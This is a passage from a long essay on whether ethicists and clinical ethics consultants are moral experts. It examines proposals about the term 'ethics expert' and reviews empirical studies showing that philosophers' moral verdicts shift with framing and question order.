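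Knowing the consensus is first of all knowing conventions. A sociologist who thought bioethics was nonsense could learn all ten of Shea's norms and report them accurately. The consensus also changes. Shea points out that in 2011 ASBH described as relatively new the standard that doctors should tell patients about errors that had seriously harmed them. A consultant who knew the older conventions perfectly might have told a doctor that he could keep quiet about such an error. If patients always had a right to know, her advice would have been wrong despite her expertise in the conventions.

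Shea goes too far, however, when he calls any match between convention and morality a coincidence. Bioethicists arrived at many of these norms partly by arguing about what was right in real cases. If the arguments were any good, the norms are more likely to be right than norms picked at random, and perhaps more likely to be right than the first reaction of an exhausted doctor or a frightened son. Knowing the consensus then gives a consultant some verdict expertise, but only to the extent that the consensus is reliable, and it is less reliable on questions where bioethicists happen to share an outlook that many patients don't.

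The consensus also has to be applied. Under it, the children should follow their mother's known wishes, but it doesn't settle whether a remark about a neighbour's stroke counts as a wish. A consultant who has heard hundreds of families report such remarks may be better than most people at judging which ones to take seriously. If she has verdict expertise of her own, it may well lie in making these judgments.

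In *Who am I to Say?*, Frush and Curlin (2026) want consultants to rely less on procedure and give what they call directive counsel. They would base this counsel on the purpose of medicine, which they take to be the patient's health. Ethics in general has no agreed aim, but if everyone in a hospital agreed that theirs was health, much as Cowley's dentist and his patients agree about stopping pain, a consultant could judge decisions by whether they served that aim.

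Frush and Curlin admit that people dispute the aim of medicine. Some think medicine should also relieve suffering or satisfy patients' preferences, which can change the verdict in a case. Frush and Curlin think a doctor who helps a patient to die acts against the purpose of medicine, but someone who gives more weight to suffering may think the opposite. The aim of health also gives the least guidance in cases like the ventilator, where no choice will restore health. Frush and Curlin respond by asking consultants to be humble, since reasonable people disagree about how far to pursue health, and candid about their reasons. This is sensible, but it leaves the consultant without an agreed standard in the cases where doctors are most likely to call her.

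### What clinicians want from a consultant

In *The VALUE Study*, Masilla, Corsano and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 staff at the Gemelli hospital in Rome, most of them physicians, who had used or taken part in its ethics service in the previous two years. Help in communicating with families came up in 68 per cent of the interviews, and the consultant's role as a mediator in 64 per cent. Interviewees valued having an outsider who could see the whole case, and many found that sharing a decision made it less frightening. They wanted quicker reports and more consultants, and several wanted consultants to learn more about the medicine practised in particular units.

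Most of those who discussed training wanted consultants to have a background in healthcare as well as ethics. Three thought only a physician should do the job. Three others were open to philosophers, whose analytical habits they thought could help with decisions.

Help in judging whether a treatment's likely benefits justified its burdens (its proportionality) also came up in 68 per cent of the interviews. The researchers recorded this theme 29 times, and ethical or moral reflection only 11 times. They conclude that clinicians see ethical analysis as secondary, and recommend more bioethics training for staff. But deciding that a treatment is too much for a patient is a moral judgment, even when doctors describe it in medical language. One interviewee, who had often asked for consultations about feeding tubes, wanted a verdict on "what was right, even morally, for the patient".

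The percentages need some caution because the interviewers' questions prompted many of the themes, and people who never use the service might want something else, or nothing. The clinicians' high satisfaction also doesn't show that the advice was correct, since a doctor may be grateful to a consultant who calmed a family down but recommended the wrong thing.

Staff in German psychiatric hospitals asked for guidance more openly. For *Types of Ethical Problems and Expertise in Clinical Ethics Consultation in Psychiatry*, Haltaufderheide, Gather and colleagues (2021) interviewed 13 people and observed four consultations. One interviewee hoped for someone like a judge she had once watched in court, who gave his ruling and then explained it to a group of students. The members of the ethics services were uneasy about this role. One said she was surely not an ethical expert, but that years of experience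 enabled her to make "somehow better judgments". She was claiming verdict expertise in one field while refusing the title of expert, though her own impression is weak evidence that her judgments were better.

### Whether the expertise transfers to other fields

Some of a medical ethics consultant's expertise would be useful in almost any field. If she left the hospital to advise a newspaper or a town council, she could still spot a bad argument, explain a moral theory and keep a meeting civil. But her knowledge of ventilators, surrogates and hospital policy would help her little, and she would have to learn which questions people in her new field regarded as settled.

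A clinical ethics consultant's judgment might transfer to other fields less well than she expects. Medicine is unusual in how often there is one person whose decision others ought to respect. When the parties can't agree, ASBH tells consultants to ask who the appropriate decision-maker is, and a patient who is awake and understands her situation may refuse any treatment. If a council is considering whether to flood a valley for a reservoir, hundreds of people will lose their homes, thousands will get water, and none of them can settle the question by refusing. A consultant who has spent twenty years finding out what each patient wants may be slow to notice how little one person's wishes help to settle such a question.

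The same difficulty can arise inside a hospital. A psychiatrist told Haltaufderheide and colleagues about a ward that had stopped locking its doors to reduce coercion. Patients kept leaving and then calling an ambulance to bring them back, and the crews complained that this kept them from other, perhaps more urgent, calls. When the researchers raised this kind of problem with an experienced member of an ethics service, she replied that for her the patient always came first, and that she wasn't sure whether the question was ethical or organisational. ASBH's draft treats organisational questions as separate work, with their own proposed competencies. Putting the patient first is a good rule for a consultant at the bedside, but she can't use it to decide what to do about the ambulances, because the people waiting for them are patients too.

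## How the word "expert" carries authority from theory to verdicts

The ambulance crews might still ask the consultant about the unlocked ward, because their question is an ethical one and the hospital describes her as its expert in ethics. People easily come to trust the verdicts of someone described this way, in hospitals and elsewhere.

Suppose a radio presenter is discussing whether the law should let people sell a kidney. She introduces her guest, who has taught moral philosophy for twenty years, as an expert in ethics, and he says that the law should forbid it. The next speaker is a bus driver who would allow it. Many listeners will give the philosopher's opinion more weight, perhaps reasoning like this:

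1. The guest is an expert in ethics.
2. Experts' judgments in their subject deserve deference.
3. So the guest's verdict on selling kidneys deserves deference.

The argument looks valid, but it uses "expert in ethics" in two senses. The guest counts as an expert because he has theory expertise, meaning that he knows the arguments about exploitation and about people's rights over their own bodies, along with the usual replies. This gives listeners a reason to defer to him about what Kant thought of selling body parts, or about whether a certain argument against kidney sales would also rule out paid surrogacy, but not yet about whether kidney sales are wrong. For that, "expert in ethics" would have to mean someone who is better than other people at knowing what is right, and twenty years of teaching do not establish that he is.

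A scholar who knows what Christians, Muslims and Buddhists have taught about life after death is an expert in religion, but few people would take her word for what happens when they die. People may be less careful to distinguish knowing ethical theories from knowing what is right because they are used to subjects like cardiology. Someone who knows the cardiology literature well is usually right about hearts too, since doctors test its claims on patients and give up many that fail.

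The conclusion about the guest could still be true. Singer argued for the missing premise, that people who know ethical theory reach more reliable verdicts. A listener who relies on the word "expert" skips that argument, as does someone who trusts an AI system's verdicts because it can explain Kant.

### The same mistake in reverse

Other listeners may think that nobody can be an expert on right and wrong, and draw the opposite conclusion:

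1. Nobody is better than other people at knowing what is right.
2. So nobody is an expert in ethics.
3. So the guest knows nothing special about the ethics of selling kidneys.

The second line is about verdicts, but the third is about everything the guest has learned. Even if the first line is true, the guest knows arguments that the bus driver has never heard. The critics of hospital consultants whom Rasmussen answered came close to this mistake by assuming that moral expertise could only be knowledge of a single moral truth.

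The bioethicist Nathan Emmerich wrote about bioethicists for the *Guardian*, and another academic summarised the piece as a warning not to give a bioethics expert's opinion more weight than anyone else's. Emmerich replied in a blog post, *A Response To*, that he does think bioethical expertise exists. He denies only that it justifies moral authority and that people can rely on an ethicist's word as they rely on a physicist's about black holes.

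The two mistakes can occur in one interview. The presenter introduces the guest as an expert, and the guest gives his verdict more confidently because of that title. When the bus driver asks what entitles him to tell other people what to do, the guest says he was only setting out the arguments. The driver may then conclude that the arguments were worthless too.

### When a verdict deserves deference

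The premise about deference is also disputable. Emmerich thinks that a doctor can take responsibility for treating a patient, but an ethicist cannot take responsibility for the people he advises. If a woman sells her kidney because a philosopher told her it was permissible, she still has to answer for it. This seems right, but it doesn't show which of them was more likely to judge correctly. Someone can be fully responsible for a decision and still be wise to rely on another person's judgment.

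Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, examines the philosopher David Enoch's example of relying on another person's moral judgement. A man in Israel notices that he tends to support each new war when it breaks out and to feel ashamed of this a few weeks later. His colleague Alon criticises the wars from the start, and the man usually comes round to Alon's view. When another war begins, the man studies the facts and thinks the war is justified, but Alon says it isn't. The man has to cast the deciding vote on funding it. Enoch thinks he should vote against the war because Alon has been right more often.

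Dowding agrees about the vote but not about the reason. He thinks the man relies on Alon only to predict what the man himself will think once he has calmed down. Dowding distinguishes Alon's cool head from superior moral knowledge. But if Alon judges wars more reliably than other people because he stays calm, he still has verdict expertise, at least about wars. Dowding also points out that the man can test Alon only against his own later opinion. This is a more serious difficulty, because the two of them could share the same mistake.

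The man defers to Alon because of Alon's record, so the example works even if Alon has never read any moral philosophy. A listener has no comparable record for the guest on the radio. A degree in philosophy is at best indirect evidence that someone's verdicts are reliable, and how good that evidence is depends on whether Singer was right.

Dowding thinks people also mistake the authority of an office for the authority of knowledge. A university's ethics committee can stop a researcher from running an experiment, which can make its members look like authorities on right and wrong. Dowding thinks this power has the same kind of source as a building inspector's power to stop a builder. The institution needs someone to interpret its rules, so it gives a group of people that job. He calls this governance authority and contrasts it with content authority, which a person has when others are justified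 in believing a claim simply because that person made it. A committee can have a lot of governance authority even if its members' moral judgments are no better than the researcher's.

### Whether to stop calling anyone an ethics expert

In 2016, the bioethicists Ana Iltis and Mark Sheehan argued that "ethics expert" can only mean an expert in knowing what ought to be done, or someone who judges this better than non-experts do. Anyone who claims such expertise then has to explain what it consists of. They could say what moral truth is and how people discover it. Or they could give a theory of ethics that connects skill in some other field with better judgments about what ought to be done, and say by what standard those judgments are better.

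A hospital could try the second kind of explanation by saying that its consultant is unusually good at finding out what unconscious patients would have wanted, and that doctors ought to do what the patient would have wanted. Together these claims would make her an expert in what ought to be done for unconscious patients. But the claim about what doctors ought to do is a moral one, and the hospital would have to defend it against people who believe doctors should preserve life whatever the patient wanted.

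Iltis and Sheehan accepted that consultants can be experts in other things, but doubted that they are experts in knowing what ought to be done. They did not deny that ethics experts could exist. They concluded that people should stop calling consultants ethics experts, and hoped this would also free consultation from worries about moral authority. A hospital that took this advice could describe its consultant's specific expertise, such as knowing the law on surrogates or running a family meeting.

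This proposal is too strict as an account of what the phrase means. People do call someone an expert in ethics because she knows the subject, just as they call a scholar an expert in religion. Shea's distinction between Real and Conventional Ethics suggests that the phrase can even mean that she knows what bioethicists have agreed on. The proposal is much better as advice, because the inference from theory to verdicts depends on the phrase, and dropping the phrase prevents it.

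The proposal also has a drawback. A consultant sometimes has to tell people that an option is unacceptable, as the one in the ventilator case did when a doctor suggested withdrawing the machine overnight and telling the children afterwards. If she can't claim to know what ought to be done, it is unclear why anyone should accept her objection. In the ventilator case, ordinary decency was reason enough, and she could also have cited the hospital's rules. But a doctor might propose something less obviously wrong, such as not telling a family about a slim chance of recovery so that they can let go more easily. A consultant who calls this unacceptable needs some reason to think her judgment is better than the doctor's, whatever title the hospital gives her.

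### Several kinds of ethics expertise

Almassi (2019), in *Skepticism and Pluralism on Ethics Expertise*, would keep the phrase "ethics expertise" but drop the idea that it names one thing. He separates three sceptical claims: that ethics expertise does not exist, that nobody can know who has it, and that society should not treat anyone as having it. He thinks three questionable assumptions make these claims more attractive than they should be.

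One assumption is that ethics expertise has a single core or a fixed set of features. On this view, if the radio guest argues brilliantly but can't comfort a grieving donor's family, either ethics expertise consists in skill in argument or he isn't an expert. A pluralist can say he has one kind of ethics expertise and lacks another.

People may also assume that ethics expertise is the same as ethicists' expertise. A transplant nurse who has talked with hundreds of donors may be very good at noticing when a brother has been pressured into offering a kidney, though nobody would call her an ethicist. People who look for ethics expertise only among ethicists will overlook her, and if ethicists then disappoint them, they may decide that nobody has ethics expertise.

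The remaining assumption is that people must defer to the moral judgments of anyone with ethics expertise. Almassi rejects this too, which leaves the inference about the radio guest without support. The guest can be an expert in ethics, and listeners can learn a great deal from him, but they don't have to accept his verdict.

*The Issue of Expertise in Clinical Ethics* (Agich 2009) similarly distinguishes what a consultant should know from the skills and traits she needs to do the job well, and attributes some of the controversy over expertise and authority to people's failure to make this distinction. Bina and colleagues are also pluralists, since they count both theorists and people like Julie as moral experts.

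Pluralism about ethical expertise answers the mistake of thinking that ethicists know nothing special, because doubts about one kind of expertise don't count against the others. It helps less with the opposite mistake of overestimating what ethicists know. The more abilities the phrase "ethics expert" covers, the more people can claim it, and a listener still can't tell which ability the presenter means. A pluralist has to name the kind of expertise each time, and would then hardly need the general phrase.

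### Expertise that almost everyone has

Priaulx and colleagues think the dispute goes wrong because of what philosophers assume about expertise in general. In their view, philosophers confuse expertise with authority and assume that some people can have it only if others lack it. Archard, for example, considered whether everyone is a moral expert but quickly dismissed the idea, because it doesn't normally make sense to say that everyone is an expert in something. Since he also thought that ordinary people and philosophers share the same basic moral knowledge, he had to conclude that there are no moral experts.

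To avoid this choice, Priaulx and colleagues turn to the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who base expertise on tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words and to some extent cannot put into words. People acquire it by spending time with others who have it. Almost everyone who grows up in Britain learns to speak English this way, so Collins and Evans call speaking English a ubiquitous expertise there, but a specialist one in Spain. Collins spent three decades talking to physicists who study gravitational waves. He can't do their research, but he learned to discuss parts of it so well that people can't tell his answers from a physicist's.

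In Priaulx and colleagues' account, most adults have ubiquitous moral expertise because they have learned from one another how to make moral judgments in daily life. Members of ethics committees can acquire specialist expertise by taking part in the committee's work. Moral philosophers do not qualify just by being philosophers, but they bring technical skills, such as explaining what a theory implies or checking whether someone's reasoning is consistent. Priaulx and colleagues conclude that philosophers can be specialist members of a larger community of moral experts, but they deny that everyone in that community judges equally well.

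Collins and Evans also separate the technical part of a decision from the political part. Experts have authority over technical matters, but this does not entitle them to decide what society should do. A kidney specialist can say how many donors suffer complications, but parliament decides whether to permit kidney sales. The line is harder to draw in ethics, because people would ask a moral expert whether the sales are wrong, and that question is also much of what parliament has to decide.

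This theory makes it easy to say that moral expertise exists, mainly because the expertise it describes requires less than verdict expertise. Priaulx and colleagues consider agreement with other people's decisions largely irrelevant to the everyday skill. So two neighbours can both have ubiquitous moral expertise and reach opposite verdicts about selling kidneys, and at least one of them will be wrong. Likewise, someone who has spent ten years on an ethics committee may have absorbed its habits, including the bad ones.

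Priaulx and colleagues also criticise comparative definitions of expertise too harshly when they call them "all or nothing". Chess ratings are entirely comparative, yet they distinguish fine degrees of skill. Similarly, a person can be slightly better than her neighbours at moral judgment without our having to call them incompetent.

In *Moral expertise in the clinic*, McClimans and Slowther (2016) argue that the worry about ethicists' authority is exaggerated, since medicine and science depend on value judgments too. A doctor who recommends a drug has usually weighed a longer life against the side effects, and patients accept her as an expert without thinking she may overrule them. The argument is fairly convincing, but the same point could equally be a reason to question doctors more closely about the values behind their advice.

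### Philosophers who refused the title

Some philosophers who hold positions as ethics specialists do not want to be called experts. For *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, Gauckler (2021) interviewed eight philosophers in Germany in autumn 2018. A committee there has to approve a drug trial before it begins. Most committee members are doctors. Each committee must have a lawyer, and most have someone with experience in ethics, but few of their statutes call for a philosopher. Gauckler searched the membership lists of all the committees at German universities and medical associations, and followed up other people's suggestions, to find current or former members who had a degree in philosophy but no medical degree or other training that might explain their appointment. She found about ten, of whom seven agreed to take part. The eighth interviewee came from the national committee on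 stem cell research, on which one of the seven had also served.

The interviewees generally agreed that they were not ethics experts in the sense of being able to tell the other committee members what was right. One said that a professional ethicist can't just announce the solution, because many ethical questions have no right or wrong answer. Gauckler repeatedly used words like "expert" and "expertise", but the interviewees rarely did. They preferred to talk about particular competencies, such as sorting out positions, checking a text for clarity and coherence, and noticing when the committee had become so fixed on one value that it was forgetting another.

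The interviewees disagreed about how philosophical their work was. Several thought they were useful partly because they were not doctors. They read the leaflets written for patients and could tell whether a layperson would understand them and whether the wording was suggestive. One said that "a woman on the street" could contribute the patient's perspective just as well, and that an online course in medical ethics could teach the little Kant the job required. Another saw considerable overlap with lawyers' work, since both jobs involve applying general rules to particular cases. The interviewees largely agreed that a utilitarian and a Kantian would do the same job on the committee.

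Yet all eight were given their places because of their knowledge or experience of ethics. Gauckler infers that whoever appointed them probably thought they had something like expertise, and she suspects that they rejected the title because they understood it too narrowly. She proposes using "moral expertise" for knowing the answers to moral questions and "ethics expertise" for the knowledge and skills that help people reach a justified answer. By these definitions, the interviewees were right to deny having moral expertise, but they did have ethics expertise.

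The interviews are better evidence of how these philosophers see themselves than of what they can do. Only eight were interviewed, and Gauckler warns that questions about whether committees need philosophers may have made them defensive. How modest or confident they were doesn't show whether they had verdict expertise. Their modesty also isn't typical of the profession. Bina and colleagues cite a survey of more than four thousand philosophers in almost a hundred countries, in which nearly half thought that philosophers have both better analytical skills in moral matters and better knowledge of what is right on particular occasions.

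The interviewees said that they could not tell anyone what was right, yet they belonged to committees that decide whether a study is ethically acceptable, and researchers must obey those decisions. Dowding's idea of governance authority explains how this is possible. The law gives the committee its power, and a member can use that power conscientiously without claiming to know better than the researchers. But a patient who reads that an ethics committee approved a trial may think that experts in right and wrong have vouched for it.

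### How to introduce an ethicist

These proposals would lead the radio presenter to introduce her guest differently, and to ask him different things.

| Proposal | How she might introduce him | What she might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Iltis and Sheehan | As someone who has studied the arguments about kidney sales and the laws of several countries | What the arguments are and how the laws differ |
| Gauckler | As an ethics expert, though not a moral expert | Which considerations the discussion has neglected |
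| Almassi | As one of several guests with different kinds of ethics expertise, including a transplant nurse | What each guest's own experience or training has taught them |
| Priaulx and colleagues | As a specialist among people who can all make moral judgments | Whether the callers' views are consistent, with time for them to reply |
| Dowding | By any office he holds, such as a seat on an official committee | What the committee recommended and why |

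Gauckler's wording would probably fail on the radio, because most people use "moral" and "ethical" interchangeably. It might work in a committee whose members had agreed on it. Iltis and Sheehan's approach needs no special vocabulary, and listeners learn from it what the guest is likely to know better than they do.

Committees could be equally specific when they appoint people. "Experience in ethics" could describe a Kant scholar, a hospital chaplain or a doctor who has taken a short course. One of Gauckler's interviewees thought a literary scholar would do as well as a philosopher if a committee mainly wanted someone to catch suggestive wording in leaflets. If a committee wants someone who knows the debates about testing drugs on children, it should say so and will probably have to look for a person trained in research ethics.

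A careful introduction won't help much if the presenter's next question is whether kidney sales should be legal. The guest can still say what he thinks, explain which premise he is relying on, and add that many people who know the arguments as well as he does reject that premise. If his verdicts are more reliable than the bus driver's, some listeners will then give them less weight than they deserve. To ask for more weight, he would have to offer some evidence that people with his training judge better.

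## What studies of philosophers show about their moral judgments

Researchers can't directly measure whether ethicists answer hard moral questions correctly more often than other people do, because nobody has a list of answers that people on both sides of those questions would accept. They have had to rely on indirect evidence. Some have asked philosophers how good they think philosophers are at moral judgment. Others have tested whether philosophers' verdicts change with something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the questions.

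### What philosophers believe

*An empirical perspective on moral expertise* (Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) reports the survey that Bina and colleagues cited. It covered 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, about a third of whom had served as expert advisers. The survey separately measured beliefs about the ability to analyse moral problems, which is close to theory expertise, and the ability to judge them, which is verdict expertise.

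About 49 per cent of the respondents thought that philosophers are better than other people at both moral analysis and moral judgment, 39 per cent that they are better only at analysis, and 11 per cent that they are better at neither. The remaining one per cent or so thought they are better only at judgment. This suggests that most of the respondents who trust philosophers' verdicts agree with Singer that analysis improves those verdicts.

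Moral philosophers, and philosophers who advise public bodies, tended to rate philosophers' judgment higher than others did, while analytic philosophers tended to rate it lower. A post on Leiter Reports, *An empirical study of philosophers' views about "moral expertise"*, calls the moral philosophers' assessment rather self-serving. A kinder explanation is that people who already trust philosophers' judgment are more likely to specialise in ethics or join a committee.

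Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan cautiously suggest that these beliefs are some evidence that philosophers judge better. Experienced physicians trust their ability to diagnose illness, and most people take that as a reason to trust it too. But a physician who diagnoses badly will eventually notice that her patients are not recovering, while a philosopher who is wrong about kidney sales may go a whole career without finding out. As Mintz-Woo pointed out, working out the implications of a false theory feels just like working out those of a true one.

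Philosophers who doubt their profession's judgment may have no better grounds. In a follow-up using the same survey, *Liberal-democratic values and philosophers' beliefs about moral expertise* (2023), Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan found that philosophers were more sceptical about moral expertise in societies that support liberal-democratic values more strongly. They suggest that some philosophers conclude there are no moral experts because they dislike the idea of experts telling citizens what is right. This is the confusion between expertise and authority that Priaulx and colleagues described. The same values may have influenced the German committee members who told Gauckler that they were not ethics experts.

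Laypeople might not look to philosophers for moral expertise. In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise* (Schmittat and Burgmer, 2020), laypeople associated moral experts with good character and concern for others, and thought formal training mattered less for them than for other experts. They suggested professional judges as an example, but the judges did not claim these qualities or strongly believe in moral expertise.

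### Testing for errors without an answer key

A researcher can sometimes show that people have made a mistake without knowing the right answer. Suppose a man judges that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley when he reads that this will save five people, but would have judged it wrong if he had read that it will kill one. Both descriptions fit the same act with the same results, so one of these judgments must be mistaken. Psychologists call it a framing effect when the wording or order of presentation changes a judgment in this way. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2016) applies this reasoning to both kinds of change.

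In the early 2000s philosophers began running experiments on intuitions and found that laypeople's judgments about thought experiments varied with seemingly irrelevant factors. Other philosophers replied that this was no reason to distrust professional philosophers, just as a layperson's mistakes about the law are no reason to distrust lawyers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann 2021) calls this reply the "expertise defence". Researchers can test it by giving professional philosophers the same cases.

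Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral scenarios to philosophers, academics in other fields, and people outside universities. One pair, the switch case and the push case, consisted of versions of the trolley and footbridge problems with a runaway boxcar. Participants rated how good or bad each act was on a seven-point scale.

People who read the push case first tended to rate the switch case about the same. Those who read the switch case first were more likely to accept it and then rate pushing as worse. The table shows how many people rated the two acts as equally good or bad.

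| Group | Switch first | Push first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and a specialisation or competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

Philosophers' moral judgments were no steadier than other people's across all the cases, which included drunk drivers with good and bad luck and people who take or fail to offer a life vest. The differences between groups were small enough that they could be due to chance, and there is no sign that training in ethics made people's judgments steadier.

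The order of the cases also affected which principles some philosophers endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. This would explain why pushing is worse than switching, since the pushed man's body stops the boxcar. Of the philosophers who read the switch case first, 62 per cent endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who read the push case first. Academics in other fields showed no clear shift. Philosophers are practised at finding principles that fit their judgments, and this skill may have helped them justify a judgment that depended on the order of the cases.

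### Whether familiarity or reflection helps

The philosopher Regina Rini found these results puzzling. Peter Singer, for example, would not have to work out whether it is consistent to save a drowning child while giving nothing to the distant poor, because he has given the same answer for decades. A philosopher who knows the trolley problem should likewise be able to report her usual view, whichever case she reads first. Rini suggested that some participants might never have formed an opinion, or that their opinions might have shifted from one occasion to another. Shifting opinions would matter less if the philosophers who held them knew that they shifted and did not build theories on them.

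Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested such possibilities with 497 philosophers, 94 per cent of whom had doctorates, and 921 academics from other fields. They asked participants whether they already knew the cases, considered themselves experts on them, and had a stable opinion about them. They also told half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

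Among all participants, the average badness rating for switching was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. Psychologists usually regard a difference of this size, 0.62 standard deviations, as medium. Order affected ratings of the push case much less. Philosophers were about as susceptible to order as other academics, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference between them. One analysis suggested a smaller order effect among philosophers, but the result was not statistically significant.

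Extra reflection did not reduce the effect of the order in which the cases were presented, nor did familiarity, claimed expertise or a supposedly stable opinion. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two acts equally when the switch case came first and 56 per cent when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the figure rose only from 42 to 52 per cent. This comparison included only 99 specialists, so their larger shift may be due to chance.

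Rini was not fully persuaded by the answers about stability, because few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable. But if philosophers were wrong to call their opinions stable, they were in no position to discount those opinions. The new study did not reproduce the effect on principles. In it, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading the switch case first, and 62 per cent after reading it second. The evidence that order changes philosophers' verdicts about cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

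Schwitzgebel and Cushman also adapted a famous problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read the same outcomes described as deaths. A second version dealt with a nuclear accident. On the first problem they read, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 79 per cent when they were described as deaths. For other academics the figures were 43 and 83 per cent. Philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect were no less influenced by the wording.

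Some of these shifts may be reasonable. Someone might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", so the wording would change the odds. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have influenced answers to the second problem as much as the first, and it did not. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that people may learn something from the first case that properly changes their view of the second. This is plausible for someone who has never seen the trolley problem, but a philosopher who has taught it for years is unlikely to learn much from reading it again.

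### Five biases and a slight advantage

Horvath and Wiegmann ran what was then the broadest test of ethicists' verdicts. In a preregistered study, they gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each designed to elicit a different known bias. In one, a man on a pier can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman in its path. Some participants read that the noise would result in the swimmers being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. They then said how strongly they agreed that the man should make the noise.

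Overall, the framing influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. In individual scenarios, Horvath and Wiegmann found a clear effect on the ethicists only in the one modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's problem. The wording of the shark case also clearly influenced the laypeople. By a more lenient statistical standard, laypeople showed a bias in four scenarios and ethicists in three.

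When Schwitzgebel asked about the ethicists' advantage in the shark case, Wiegmann acknowledged that it would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, though he would bet on finding it again. Even if the advantage is real, Horvath and Wiegmann think it gives little support to the expertise defence, because nobody could have predicted without experiments which biases ethicists would resist. They suggest that experiments might one day support a piecemeal version of the defence, on which ethicists resist particular biases better than laypeople do in particular circumstances.

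The fifth scenario illustrates the risk of relying on small experiments. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) had asked philosophers and laypeople about a visitor who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among philosophers, 36 per cent thought shooting was obligatory when the visitor was "you" and 9 per cent when he was "Jim". Laypeople showed the opposite pattern, with 19 per cent for "you" and 53 per cent for "Jim". Horvath and Wiegmann found no clear effect in either group in their larger study, and they mention another failed attempt to reproduce the 2013 result. The order and wording effects have held up better.

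Like the tests of reasoning skill, experiments that compare professionals with laypeople can't separate the effects of training from self-selection. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel therefore followed philosophy undergraduates and other students for three and a half years. According to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023), they concluded that the results fit poorly with the assumption that training improves judgments about cases, and are compatible at best with the weakest of three versions of it. The study tested students on philosophical thought experiments in general, so it is only indirect evidence about professional ethicists.

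Published experiments probably exaggerate framing effects somewhat, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments on whether describing an outcome positively or negatively changes moral judgments. Most of the 49,564 participants were not philosophers. The average effect was half a standard deviation, but it fell to 0.22 standard deviations when the researchers adjusted for unpublished results.

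Philosophers seldom work like participants in an experiment. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the usual method of ethics against sceptics who rely on findings from such experiments. An ethicist writing about the trolley problem may spend months on it, and her colleagues will send her objections. A judgment she gives on a website in under two minutes is a poor guide to the one she would reach after that work, but a better guide to the opinion she would give if a radio presenter or a tired doctor asked her on the spot.

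### How much error a framing effect reveals

If people's answers about two cases vary with the order in which they read them, the size of the gap sets a minimum on how often they are wrong. Suppose half of a group reads two cases in one order and half in the other, and 90 per cent of the first half say that the two acts are equally bad, compared with 70 per cent of the second half. Whether the acts are equally bad doesn't depend on the order. If they are, 10 per cent of the first half and 30 per cent of the second are wrong. If they are not, 90 and 70 per cent are wrong. Either way, the error rates differ by 20 points. Neither rate can be below zero, so any 20-point gap means that the higher rate is at least 20 per cent and the average is at least 10 per cent.

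If the share of people who answer yes differs by *d* between two orders, and the right answer does not depend on order, then at least *d*/2 of the answers are wrong, averaged across the two orders. The ethics specialists' answers differed by 30 points, so on average at least 15 per cent of them were wrong.

The true figure must be higher, because the specialists also disagreed so much within each order. If the two acts are equally bad, about 59 per cent of the specialists were wrong, and if they are not, about 41 per cent were. The order effect helps explain some of the error. People who disagree may all have stable views and good arguments, but when answers shift with the order of the questions, some people must be giving verdicts they would have reversed in a different order, and no philosopher would defend a verdict by citing question order.

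The calculation works only if there is one right answer. The two disease programmes produced the largest gap, 47 points, but perhaps either choice is permissible. If so, someone who chose one programme today and the other tomorrow would be fickle but not mistaken. Demaree-Cotton leaves out experiments that asked people only what they would choose, partly because a choice is not a moral verdict.

Among the experiments she includes that found a significant effect, the average gap was about 20 percentage points. She infers that about 80 per cent of people would have given the same verdict under the other frame, and thinks moral intuitions may therefore be reliable enough to count as justified until someone finds a reason against them. She adds that most of the experiments used strange dilemmas, and that framing may affect people less on everyday questions on which they hold firm views.

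This is too generous because, as McDonald and colleagues point out, a gap between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their minds. If one person in five would switch from yes to no under the new frame, and another one in five from no to yes, the totals would stay the same even though 40 per cent had changed their verdict. Measuring such changes requires giving the same people both versions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that their results strengthened the case against the reliability of moral judgments. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that framing can change how strong an intuition is without reversing it. A juror who goes from certain to barely convinced still gives the same answer but has much less reason to insist on it.

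The 80 per cent also includes people who would be wrong under both frames. Someone who firmly believes that slavery is permissible will say so regardless of the order of the questions. A group could therefore pass every test of this kind and still answer every question wrongly.

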